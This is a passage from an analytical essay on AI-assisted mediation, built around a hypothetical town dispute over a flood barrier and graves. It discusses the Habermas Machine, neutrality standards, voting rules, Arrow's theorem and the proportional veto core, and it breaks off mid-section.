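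Most of these techniques are for a chatbot that answers one person at a time, and a mediator has different needs. Refusing is nearly useless to people who have come for help with this question. It also isn't neutral here, because the town stays without a wall for as long as nobody helps. Under reflective neutrality, the AI would act as an ally to each of the ten residents instead of mediating between them. A mediator would do better to combine techniques by treating all ten uniformly, setting out the views they actually hold, and labelling any draft that leans towards one view. Since there are only ten residents, it can ask each whether it has described her view correctly, which makes it much easier to decide which views to include.

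### Who writes the rules

The parties have the best claim to choose among these techniques, because rules they have chosen are the least likely to impose an outlook. But ten residents can only choose what they understand. They can set the speaking order and decide whether the system may suggest terms, but they can't retrain the model, so a large part of its outlook will come from elsewhere.

A public authority could set minimum standards. Susskind favoured this for human mediators and suggested attaching them to courts or government offices, with their duties written into law. Governments have also begun to make demands of AI. In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, according to Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.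 Stray and colleagues criticise the tests that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic run for themselves because the methods are opaque, the key terms lack rigorous definitions, and the tests cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives. The barrier dispute doesn't follow that divide, so a model could pass every such test and still treat graves as an obstacle to engineering.

A government that demands neutrality also gets to define the term, and the government may have a stake in the dispute. If the council that wants the direct line also certifies the mediator, the descendants have good reason to object. A court or some other body outside the dispute would be a safer choice.

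In practice the developer writes most of the rules, and some developers publish them. Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, which reportedly plays a key role in training its Claude models. *Values in Conflict* (2026), a commentary from the conflict-resolution institute IFIT, counts 92 uses of the word "values" in the constitution. IFIT quotes a passage that attributes most unsafe behaviour to models with harmful values, too little knowledge or too little wisdom. It asks what "good" and "harmful" values are, since cultures often hold values that are merely different. For example, some cultures prize formality and others warmth, and the clash can feed a conflict although neither value is bad.

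The criticism is fair within its limits, but formality and warmth are an easy case. A developer who accepted IFIT's point would still have to decide whether refusing to move any grave, whatever the danger, counts as different or as harmful. IFIT also suggests chatbots that follow the predominant values of the user's place and culture by default. That would make matters worse for a mediator, because in a town split six to four it would default to the majority's values.

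IFIT's draft scoring scheme is more useful. It grades a system from 0 to 3 on five skills, including whether it detects a conflict of values and whether it can argue for both sides in good faith. To get the top mark for self-reflection, a system must be able to explain how its answer would change under a different set of default values. The residents could ask for that explanation and compare their draft with the one they would have got. A model may describe its own values incorrectly, so two actual drafts would be better evidence than a description.

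Publishing the rules doesn't give people a reason to accept them. Developers commonly shape a model's values by crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback about its answers, or writing a constitution, and one argument made in 2025 is that all three fail when people reasonably disagree. If the system leans towards moving the graves because most of a crowd would move them, a descendant who objects learns only that she is in a minority, which she already knew. If the lean comes from feedback, she learns that strangers preferred some answers to others, but she may never find out why. A constitution at least gives her principles to read, but it will include both "protect life" and "respect religious practice", and her dispute is about which should give way. None of these methods gives her evidence that the answer is right, or a decision by anyone she authorised.

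That objection is serious against a system that decides, but weaker against a mediator whose proposals she can reject, because she doesn't need a reason to defer if nobody asks her to. She still needs to know enough about the system's leanings to recognise when a draft reflects them.

### One mediator or several

If no single system can be neutral, the residents could use several with declared outlooks. One might put safety first, another might put duty to the dead first, and the two could negotiate a draft. Everyone would know what to expect from each, as they would with the retired teacher.

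Stray and colleagues prefer a source that both sides trust. They think neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust, and that rival groups that each rely on their own AI may end up without a shared picture of the world. They accept that some AI should work for advocates, but argue that a society also needs several widely trusted systems. For the residents, the danger is that each side reads only the flood figures its own system selects.

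Using several mediators doesn't remove the regress either, because somebody has to decide which outlooks get a system. Two systems would leave out the descendant who privately wants a dry house. They might also come from the same developer and share undisclosed leanings. And if their drafts differ, the residents need a rule for choosing between them.

A mixed arrangement looks better to me than either extreme. The residents could agree on one set of facts and let a single mediator run the process under rules they have approved. Anyone who wants could also have a system with a declared outlook check each draft. The timid descendant could have this done privately, without telling her relatives which outlook she had chosen.

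## Drafting a statement that opposed parties can accept

A group statement is a mediator's attempt to write down what the parties can jointly accept. Human mediators often draft one after talking to each party alone, a practice called caucusing. The best-known AI system that works this way is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities presented in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas because, in their summary, he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

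### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on groups of about five people. If the ten residents used it, the procedure would be:

1. Each resident privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, with reasons.
2. A language model reads the ten opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
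3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the 16, based on what that resident wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots, counts them and keeps the winning statement.
5. After several runs of steps 2 to 4, the residents see the winners and rank them for real.
6. Each resident privately writes a critique of the statement that came top.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The residents rank these too, and then choose between the best original and the best revision.

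The 2024 experiments used 16 candidate statements, although *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example.

The first model is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the designers trained further on statements earlier participants had rated highly. The second is much smaller and learned from participants' rankings. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one statement to the other:

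P(prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

Suppose a descendant's scores are 2 for a draft that puts her family in charge of the reburial and 1 for a draft that doesn't. The model then gives her about a 73 per cent chance of preferring the first draft.

When it counts the ballots, the system uses only the order of each person's scores. A 2022 predecessor combined the predicted approval scores themselves, for example by weighting everyone's equally or by considering only the most dissatisfied member's. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that this assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings suit an irreducible conflict better because the system never has to put the residents' values on a shared scale. However, a descendant who finds a draft unbearable counts no more than a neighbour who finds it slightly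 worse than another.

### What the experiments found

The 2024 study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators got some training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

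So the machine can write a better first draft than a motivated amateur. The experiment included no professional mediators, and neither the machine nor the amateurs could revise their drafts after hearing objections. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. The panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view, and the four descendants would probably care most about those two qualities.

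Critiques improved the drafts. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques but the system did not use them for some of the statements. The groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

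The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five such groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The score didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so mediation did more than exposure to other views. But these people never talked to each other, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine does better than a conversation. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that some of the effect comes from caucusing and not from AI.

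The researchers measured the minority's influence using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" on each question, located every opinion and statement along it, and worked out which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the critiques, so objecting helped them, but only slightly. If the majority's opinions sat at 80 on a line from 0 to 100 and the minority's at 20, this increase would move the statement from 62.6 to 58.4, about four of the 60 points between the two sides. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

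The results held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine can't check facts, so if all ten residents wrongly believed that option C would survive a big flood, a statement based on that belief could win all their votes. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to people with something to lose, because no group had to live with the consequences of its statement. The designers ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

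### Where an outlook can enter

The choice of question is the first point at which a mediator can impose an outlook. The researchers gave a language model 175 questions of their own and had it generate 10,000 more. After vetting these, partly to avoid provoking offensive comments, they kept about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objected in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that this leaves the agenda to an AI system and its designers, when people in a democracy should control it themselves. He points out that one of the 175 asks whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which suggests that they have already gone up a lot. He concedes that writing the questions isn't strictly part of the machine, and the residents could easily write their own. But the vetting also limits what the results show. A dispute in which one side says "they are only bones" might not have passed, so the results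 come from milder disagreements.

Someone can also restrict the discussion without choosing the question. Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes a chatbot that a new Japanese party, Team Mirai, used in 2026 to discuss its policies with voters. The chatbot's published code contained a list of blocked terms that limited its answers on some issues, and the Anthropic model it ran on had its own restrictions. A mediator with a filter against graphic talk of corpses might avoid the subject the descendants had come to discuss.

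The categories a system uses can favour one side before anyone writes an opinion. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the term "ontological flattening" for cases in which a system turns a contested meaning into a fixed category, treats the category as neutral, and gives the people affected no way to change it. Flattening differs from ordinary bias, such as putting a burial ground in the wrong category, because it concerns who chose the categories. If the mediator's form has the headings "affected residents" and "features of the site", the dead will appear under the second, though some descendants would say they belong under the first.

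In one of Mushkani's cases, people in a project on public spaces proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared images on these criteria, and a majority vote turned their answers into training data. Many comparisons came out neutral, which could mean that the image showed too little, that two considerations balanced, or that the raters disagreed. A mediator would need to know which of these it was. The cases come from Mushkani's own studies of urban AI, so they illustrate how flattening can happen but not how common it is.

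The Habermas Machine does better than a form with fixed headings, because the residents can describe the graves in their own words. The study's measurements are cruder. If the question is "Should the town build along the direct line?", a resident who wants the graves moved without ceremony would answer yes, and so would a descendant who accepts the line only if her family controls the reburial. The measure of division would count them as agreeing. Mushkani accepts that every system has to simplify, and thinks this is legitimate if the scope is limited, the reasons are on record, dissent remains visible, and the people affected can demand changes. A mediator could meet most of these conditions by showing the residents its list of issues before drafting and letting them rename or add to it.

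The simulated election can choose only from the drafts the first model has written. If all 16 are versions of option B, B will win even when the ballots are accurate and counted fairly. The designers acknowledged in 2026 that their system had no special mechanism for variety and only prevented exact duplicates. They would like the pool to reflect the spread of opinion in the group. A simple safeguard is to let any resident add a draft. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform with a similar feature, where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users and can add a statement when they judge that an important position is missing.

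### When the predictions are wrong

The second model's predictions determine which drafts people see, so its mistakes can do harm even if it is right on average. Suppose that three of the six and all four descendants prefer draft Y to draft X. Y should win by seven votes to three. If the model predicts the six correctly but gets three of the four descendants wrong, X wins by six votes to four. The model would be right about seven of the ten residents, which might look respectable in a test, but all its errors would be about descendants and would favor X. The residents later rank several winners themselves, but they would never see Y if it lost every simulated election.

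Errors of this kind are likely to affect some people more than others. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may misread people from under-represented groups, people who find it hard to put their views into words, and people who don't write standard English. If an elderly descendant writes only two lines, "My mother is there. Leave her be," the model may not be able to tell whether she would accept a reburial that the family controlled. One of the six who writes 200 words about flood levels is much easier to predict.

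The designers found that their small model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model of the time, because they had trained theirs on such rankings. That comparison is two years old and current models may well do better, but a town that pastes residents' opinions into a general chatbot can't assume it will match the accuracy of the 2024 system.

HABERMOLT provides some evidence that when a system fills gaps in its knowledge of people, the opinions it writes for them become more alike. Each user's agent writes opinions from a stored profile, with or without a fresh interview on the topic. Within each deliberation, opinions written from the profile alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions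 more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the users' views, though only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the people who completed one may have been unusual. If they are right, asking the elderly descendant two more questions would help more than giving the system a long file about her.

### Agreement that depends on vague wording

Everyone may endorse a statement because it says very little. Suppose the mediator offers the residents these two drafts:

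- **Bland:** "We all want our homes to be safe, and we all respect those who came before us. The town should find a balanced solution that takes every view into account."
- **Substantive:** "The town will build along the direct line. The descendants will choose the new burial ground, the rites and the date, and the town will pay. Digging will start only after they have approved the plan in writing. If they have not done so by 1 March, both sides will return to mediation."

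All ten could sincerely sign the first draft. The six would read it as support for B and the four as support for C, and someone who wanted A could argue that moving the graves at all was a form of respect. The second draft gives people several things to reject. One of the six may dislike the descendants' veto, and a descendant who thinks that no grave may be moved will refuse to sign. Training a system only on endorsement would therefore tend to favor the first draft.

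Using rankings instead of approval scores doesn't remove the problem. Add a third draft built around option C, and suppose the residents rank the drafts as follows:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the six | B draft | Bland | C draft |
| Two of the six | Bland | B draft | C draft |
| The four descendants | C draft | Bland | B draft |

The bland draft beats both the B draft and the C draft by six votes to four. It therefore wins under the Habermas Machine's rule, although only two people ranked it first.

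The residents would discover the problem when somebody had to hire a digger, but a mediator can find it earlier by asking each of them which of the five options the draft rules out. If the six say it rules out C and the four say it rules out B, they have agreed only on the wording.

This seems to have been less of a problem in small groups than the example suggests, since the outside panel found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones. But improving on a vaguer human draft is a low standard, and the designers warn that in large groups the same method might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

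Low and colleagues looked for this trade-off by comparing ten ways of producing a statement across ten of HABERMOLT's deliberations. Two AI models judged which statements represented each user best and rated how close each statement was to a workable policy, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. They ranked the platform's own method, which uses agents' rankings, as the most representative, but gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 for practicality. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

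Low and colleagues report that agents didn't recognise the specific statement as theirs, but the two judges disagreed about this. One judge rated it as representing users better than a plain baseline in 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent. The platform's own method scored 62 and 93 per cent, so the specific statement did worse by 36 percentage points with the first judge and 6 with the second. It makes sense that a statement with a deadline in it will lose some support, but how much is still unknown, and no people took part in the judging.

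Vague agreement can have some value. Tessler and colleagues (2026) define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which needn't be what they deeply believe. They add that a statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. For the barrier, it might read: "We agree that options A and E are unacceptable. We disagree about whether any grave may be moved." All ten might endorse that too, and it eliminates two of the five options. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) would similarly require every draft to include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. He hasn't tested the proposal, but it would at least make a bland draft harder to write, because the mediator would have to say what the residents still disagreed about.

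### Whether agreement should be the goal

Palomo Hernández thinks that the machine's designers value agreement too highly. He says Habermas held that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, not that they should end up agreeing. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus unattainable. For Habermas, a discussion that ends in disagreement can still improve people's reasons and make a later decision more legitimate. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine has failed if it produces no agreement, and that it treats any agreement it does produce as final.

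This is partly unfair, because the machine can return a statement that records a disagreement, and nothing stops people from reopening the question later. But the simulated election always has a winner. If the residents dislike all 16 drafts, the system still presents the one they would dislike least, and a ranking doesn't let them reject all of them. A mediator can correct this by asking each resident, after the ranking, whether they would sign the statement.

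His other main complaint is that the participants never argue with one another. They write an opinion, rank some statements, write a critique and rank again, all in private. He thinks that if they change their minds, it can't be through exchanging reasons with equals, because they interact only with a machine that predicts what each person will accept. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises related concerns about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whom it includes and what it means for people's practical autonomy.

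Private mediation would prevent a descendant in the barrier dispute from asking one of the six, "Would you do this to your own mother?" and watching him try to answer. That question might influence him more than any draft, though it might also end the meeting. The participants did read one another's reasons in the statements, and in surveys they often reported learning about other viewpoints and rarely felt pressure to adopt one. Privacy also protects a descendant who would rather have a dry house but is too timid to say so in front of the others. The designers accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and say nobody knows how much this affects whether an agreement lasts. The ten residents will go on living beside the same river, so they probably need some private mediation and some direct conversation.

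Palomo Hernández also makes a political criticism, that the machine takes opinions only from individuals and leaves out the organisations that usually connect small discussions with wider politics. The critics worry more broadly that treating conflict as a technical problem distracts people from unequal power. The four descendants might do better as an association with a lawyer than as four individuals giving their opinions privately. Palomo Hernández suspects that research of this kind helps Google by making AI look harmless and weakening demands for regulation. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, and the drafts could be fair even if he is right. His suspicion is still a good reason for outsiders to test the machine. When he wrote, only its designers had done so, and his own criticism relies on their published descriptions.

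Wichers makes the argument in terms closer to Isaiah Berlin's. If some values can't be reconciled, she argues, democracy should let people lose and keep arguing, and a system that aims at agreement has already settled a question that should stay open. She thinks a better objective couldn't fix this, because any system that optimises has to favour something. She also quotes the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who warned that people may examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is more neutral than a person.

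Her argument is strong against a government that replaces public debate with such a system, but the ten residents chose to seek a settlement and can stop when they like. Sætra's warning does apply to them. The 2024 panel thought the machine's statements sounded less like one person's opinion, and a descendant with that impression may check the draft less carefully for passages that favour the wall.

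### Letting people correct the machine

In their 2026 paper, the designers answer some of these criticisms by describing the machine's output as a proposal that people can criticise, revise and reject. They also suggest changes to the system, the most ambitious of which is for large groups. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could read the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions.

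The designers haven't tested this arrangement, and it could make minority views harder to see. Suppose 100 of the thousand people are descendants. If one sits at each table, each table's statement may give their view about a tenth of the weight. The next round then compares 100 statements that all lean the same way, and none puts the descendants' case first. If the descendants fill ten tables instead, ten statements will present their case at full strength. Whoever assigns the seats could therefore influence the result as much as whoever writes the question.

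The other suggestion suits a small group better. The system would show each person its prediction of how she would rank the drafts and let her correct it, or would ask her a question when the prediction was uncertain. The elderly descendant would see that the system had put the B draft second on her list, and could move it to the bottom. This would deal with mistaken predictions, but it could also help people manipulate the result, and the designers admit that their system assumes people state their views sincerely.

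Zaghouani would extend the right of correction to the wording. His system would link each clause of a draft to the opinions behind it. To check a link, it would remove an opinion, rewrite the clause and compare the two versions. Participants could challenge three clauses per round, and people from under-represented groups could challenge more. If the draft promised to move the graves "where practicable", the descendants could find out who had asked for those words, or that nobody had and the model had added them.

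People may not use such rights. On HABERMOLT, users can change anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to check its most doubtful contribution. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. They had less reason to care than the descendants do, since their agents could join discussions without their knowledge and at least one interview was on a trivial topic, comparing bananas with blueberries. Still, the low number suggests that a mediator shouldn't treat silence as evidence that its predictions are correct.

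A group of ten may be safest relying on predictions as little as possible. The designers needed a model of each person partly because nobody wants to read hundreds of drafts. But a resident could read 16 drafts of 126 words, about 2,000 words in total, in ten minutes. The residents could rank all 16 themselves, along with any they had written, and the mediator would then need only a fair way to combine the ten rankings.

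## Choosing among drafts when the parties rank them differently

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several people's rankings or scores into one choice. The mediator needs one as soon as the ten residents have judged the drafts, and well-known rules can give different answers from the same judgements. Suppose there is one draft for each of the five options and the residents score them from 0 to 10. To keep the arithmetic short, everyone on the same side gives the same scores:

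| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of the four | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Total for all ten | 60 | 64 | 54 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest score from anyone | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Option A, which moves the graves without ceremony, wins under majority rule because six residents prefer it to every other option. A also wins under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. This method compares the options in pairs, and an option that beats all the others wins. If the majorities run in a circle, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories between options. B wins if the scores are added up. C wins under a rule that protects the worst-off person by selecting the option whose lowest score is highest. C also wins under maximum equal approval, which selects the option where the two sides' approval is closest to equal.

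A mediator could truthfully present draft A, B or C as the result of the residents' own answers. A developer who fixed the rule for choosing among the drafts in advance would have decided the matter for the residents, perhaps without considering graves at all.

### Why adding scores needs a common scale

B's victory depends on the assumption that a point from a descendant is worth the same as a point from one of the six. Suppose the mediator multiplies the four's scores by a weight *w*. The totals become:

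- A: 60
- B: 48 + 16*w*
- C: 30 + 24*w*
- D: 12 + 28*w*
- E: 40*w*

A has the highest total when *w* is below 0.75, B when it is between 0.75 and 2, and E when it is above 2, so whoever sets *w* determines which draft wins. Leaving it at 1 because everyone used the same form is also a decision. A descendant may use 0 for desecration and 10 for peace, while a neighbour on high ground may use the same scores for a bad plan and a good one. Both have filled in the form correctly, but their answers don't show how much a point from one should count relative to a point from the other.

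Protecting the worst-off person also requires a common scale. Baccelli (2022) explains in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that the worst-off rule compares how well off people are, whereas a sum compares their gains and losses. If the weight *w* rises above 1.25, the worst-off rule switches from C to B, which the six prefer, because the higher scores make the descendants look better off. The four would therefore gain from high numbers under the sum but from low numbers under the worst-off rule.

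The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that such comparisons between people had "no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks policies by their effect on welfare may be justified in using measurements of welfare that are comparable between people. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* also defends such comparisons in the theory of voting. Sen's and Lehtinen's positions are reasonable for someone who has to judge what is best for a society. A mediator has less reason to compare the parties' losses, because it needs to find terms they will accept and has no authority to decide whose loss is greater.

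An AI system can also supply the common scale without anyone noticing. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to protect the least satisfied participant when generating a statement. They give a language model each person's opinion in turn, measure how improbable the proposed statement is given that opinion, and judge the statement by the person whose opinion makes it most improbable. This puts everyone on one scale, but the scale measures the probability of text rather than anyone's satisfaction. Given the elderly descendant's two short lines, the model might rate a draft as improbable because of its style, even if she could accept its terms.

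Rankings avoid the problem because multiplying the four's scores by any positive *w* leaves their order unchanged. But rankings, like the Habermas Machine's ballots, omit strength of feeling. They show that the four prefer B to A, but not that each of them gains four points if B replaces A, while each of the six loses two.

### What Arrow's theorem shows

Rankings can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose one resident prefers draft B to C to D, a second prefers C to D to B, and a third prefers D to B to C. Two of the three prefer B to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to B, so each draft loses a majority vote to one of the others.

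Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
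- Nobody is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people order those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The theorem has limited relevance to the barrier because the ten residents' rankings contain no circle. The options lie on a line from A to E, and each resident likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Majority voting usually works well with such "single-peaked" preferences, and here it produces the ranking A, B, C, D, E, which is the same as the ranking of the six. The result is consistent, but the four get the option they like least. Arrow's condition against dictators doesn't help them, since it only rules out a single person who always prevails, not a group of six.

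Several rules avoid the theorem's result by dropping one of its conditions or using more information. The Borda count, which gives five points for a first place, four for a second and so on, violates the last condition. In the barrier case, A gets 34 points, B 32 and C 30. A single descendant could make B win by falsely ranking it first, and the six could then retaliate by ranking B last. Borda reportedly told critics who raised this problem that he intended his scheme for honest people.

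Residents could instead grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent", and the mediator could compare each option's median grade. But six of the ten would give A the top grade, so A would win again. Arrow accepted late in life that grades allow possibilities his theorem had left out, but if people have different standards for "excellent", their grades may carry no more information than rankings do. Sen showed that even precise scores don't escape the theorem unless they are comparable between people.

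Baccelli argues that the escape routes are more alike than social choice theorists tend to assume. Giving up the last condition indirectly allows some comparisons between people. The Borda count, for example, treats one step down a list as the same size for everyone. A descendant for whom the step from B to A is enormous might object to Borda for the same reason she objected to *w*.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent us from combining the rankings that values such as safety and duty to the dead give the five options. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every conceivable set of rankings. That makes sense for people, because their preferences could have been different, but a moral value can rank given options in only one way, so a method for weighing values doesn't have to handle every ranking. The theorem therefore doesn't show that values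 are incommensurable or that all settlements are arbitrary. However, any rule for combining the residents' own rankings must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, and they can reasonably ask which ones their mediator's rule violates.

### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a way to protect minorities without comparing strength of feeling. His proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can block, where a group's power to block grows with its size. In the version that *k-Approval Veto* (2025) sets out, a group blocks an option if everyone in the group prefers enough other options to it:

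group's share of the voters > 1 − preferred options' share of all the options

For the barrier, the calculation goes like this:

1. The four are 40 per cent of the residents, so they can block an option if they all prefer more than 60 per cent of the list to it. That means at least four options out of five.
2. They prefer four options to A and can block it. They prefer only three to B, which is exactly 60 per cent and not enough.
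3. The six need to prefer more than 40 per cent of the list, or at least three options.
4. They prefer three options to D and four to E, so they can block both. They prefer only two to C.
5. A group with members from both sides can't block anything, because the two sides disagree about every pair of options.
6. B and C remain.

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) offers another way to see the result, which is to give each voter slightly less than *m*/*n* vetoes, where *m* is the number of options and *n* the number of voters. Each resident has just under half a veto. Together, the four have just under two vetoes and can remove one option, while the six have just under three and can remove two. Three descendants would also be enough to block A, so the one who privately wants a dry house could drop out and her relatives would still be protected. Two would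 not be enough, however strongly they felt.

Moulin also proved that some option always survives, as *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) notes. Often more than one does, and the residents must still choose among them. B would win a majority vote against C and has the higher Borda count, while C is better for the worst-off resident. The core excludes the option that would have humiliated the four and the two that would have left the six without a wall, but it doesn't determine how the residents should weigh safety against the graves.

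### When a model can write any number of drafts

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose using the veto core in AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine. They criticise the Schulze method because it lets even a slight majority override a minority. The 2024 experiments found that minorities influenced the final statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this was an average, and they want a guarantee for every group.

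In one example, a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting draft wins under Schulze. The method ignores duplicates by design, so the 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one would. Under the veto core, a group of slightly more than 1 per cent of voters can block the insulting draft if they all prefer the 99 neutral drafts to it. Any one of the ten residents who shares that preference could therefore block it alone.

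A language model can write an endless number of drafts, so nobody can count what share of "all the options" a group prefers. Chooi and colleagues use probability instead. A group's preferred drafts count according to how likely the model is to produce them. They also add a small margin, *ε*, to what a group needs before it can block:

probability of the preferred drafts > 1 − group's share of the voters + *ε*

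The margin ensures that drafts nobody can block make up at least a share *ε* of the model's output. Without it, there might be no such draft. For example, if each draft in an endless series were better for everybody than the last, all the voters together could block any draft in favour of the next.

A good draft is fairly easy to produce but much harder to identify. With a margin of 0.1, about 30 drafts will include an acceptable one at least 95 per cent of the time. The number of drafts and questions needed to identify it grows roughly with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the margin, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For the same margin and confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many questions to voters. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population, so the questions are a lighter burden for a country than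 for a village.

In their procedure, the mediator collects many drafts, picks a voter at random, asks which remaining draft she likes least, and discards it. It repeats this until one draft is left. The procedure uses large numbers so that the effects of chance in picking voters even out. With the residents' five options, there would be only four deletions, and about 13 per cent of the time members of the six would make all four, leaving A as the last draft.

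Ten residents can remove most of the chance from the choice by taking turns to strike out one draft each from eleven supplied by the mediator. The remaining draft is certain to be in the veto core for those eleven. The order of turns can still affect which acceptable draft remains, so the residents might draw lots to set the order.

### What the simulations found

Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on simulated people. For each of six political topics, they gave a language model, GPT-5 mini, 100 invented personas. It wrote a statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The rules saw only 20 voters and 20 statements at a time. The researchers scored each winner by the smallest margin *ε* at which nobody in the full population could block it, so zero is the best possible score. These are the averages for three of the topics:

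| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant run-off | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0050 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

Veto by consumption finds a member of the veto core by having all voters gradually eliminate their least favourite remaining options at the same speed. In the barrier case, B and C would disappear last and at the same moment. The method's success here is to be expected, because the test measures what it is designed to achieve. It is more informative that, on all six topics, choosing the statement with the most first places did worse than choosing one at random, since a statement can please its supporters and be intolerable to everyone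 else.

The case against Schulze looks weaker in these figures than in the insult example. Its average on abortion roughly means that a mediator would have to ignore about 1 per cent of the voters before nobody could block the winner. Option A in the barrier case scores 0.2 on the same measure, because the residents form two solid camps and the simulated voters did not. Schulze may therefore do little harm in an ordinary mixed group but a lot in a divided one, which is the kind most likely to need a mediator. One model played all the voters in the main tests, though the rules ranked in the same order on existing preference datasets.

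Chooi and colleagues also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement without any voting. It did well with a mixed population. On abortion, it scored 0.0103 when given only the topic, about the same as Schulze, and 0.0030 when it also saw 20 statements and their rankings. It did worse when all the voters were conservative personas. On the same topic, it scored 0.2775 with only the topic and 0.1980 with the statements and rankings, both worse than a random statement (0.1751). Descriptions of the voters improved its score to 0.1065, still much worse than the 0.0013 for veto by consumption.

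The experiment is good evidence against letting a model judge common ground unaided. The model had the conservatives' rankings and still wrote statements that a large share of them could have blocked. Abortion was the worst case, while on healthcare the model's statements beat random ones even with conservative voters. A mediator that drafts freely and then lets the residents strike out drafts is safer than one that produces only a single answer.

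### Who decides what is in the pile

The veto core has a serious weakness, which is that a group's power to block depends on what else the model tends to write. Suppose the model's drafts are all versions of the residents' five options, and the residents are indifferent between versions of the same option. Their rankings stay exactly as they were:

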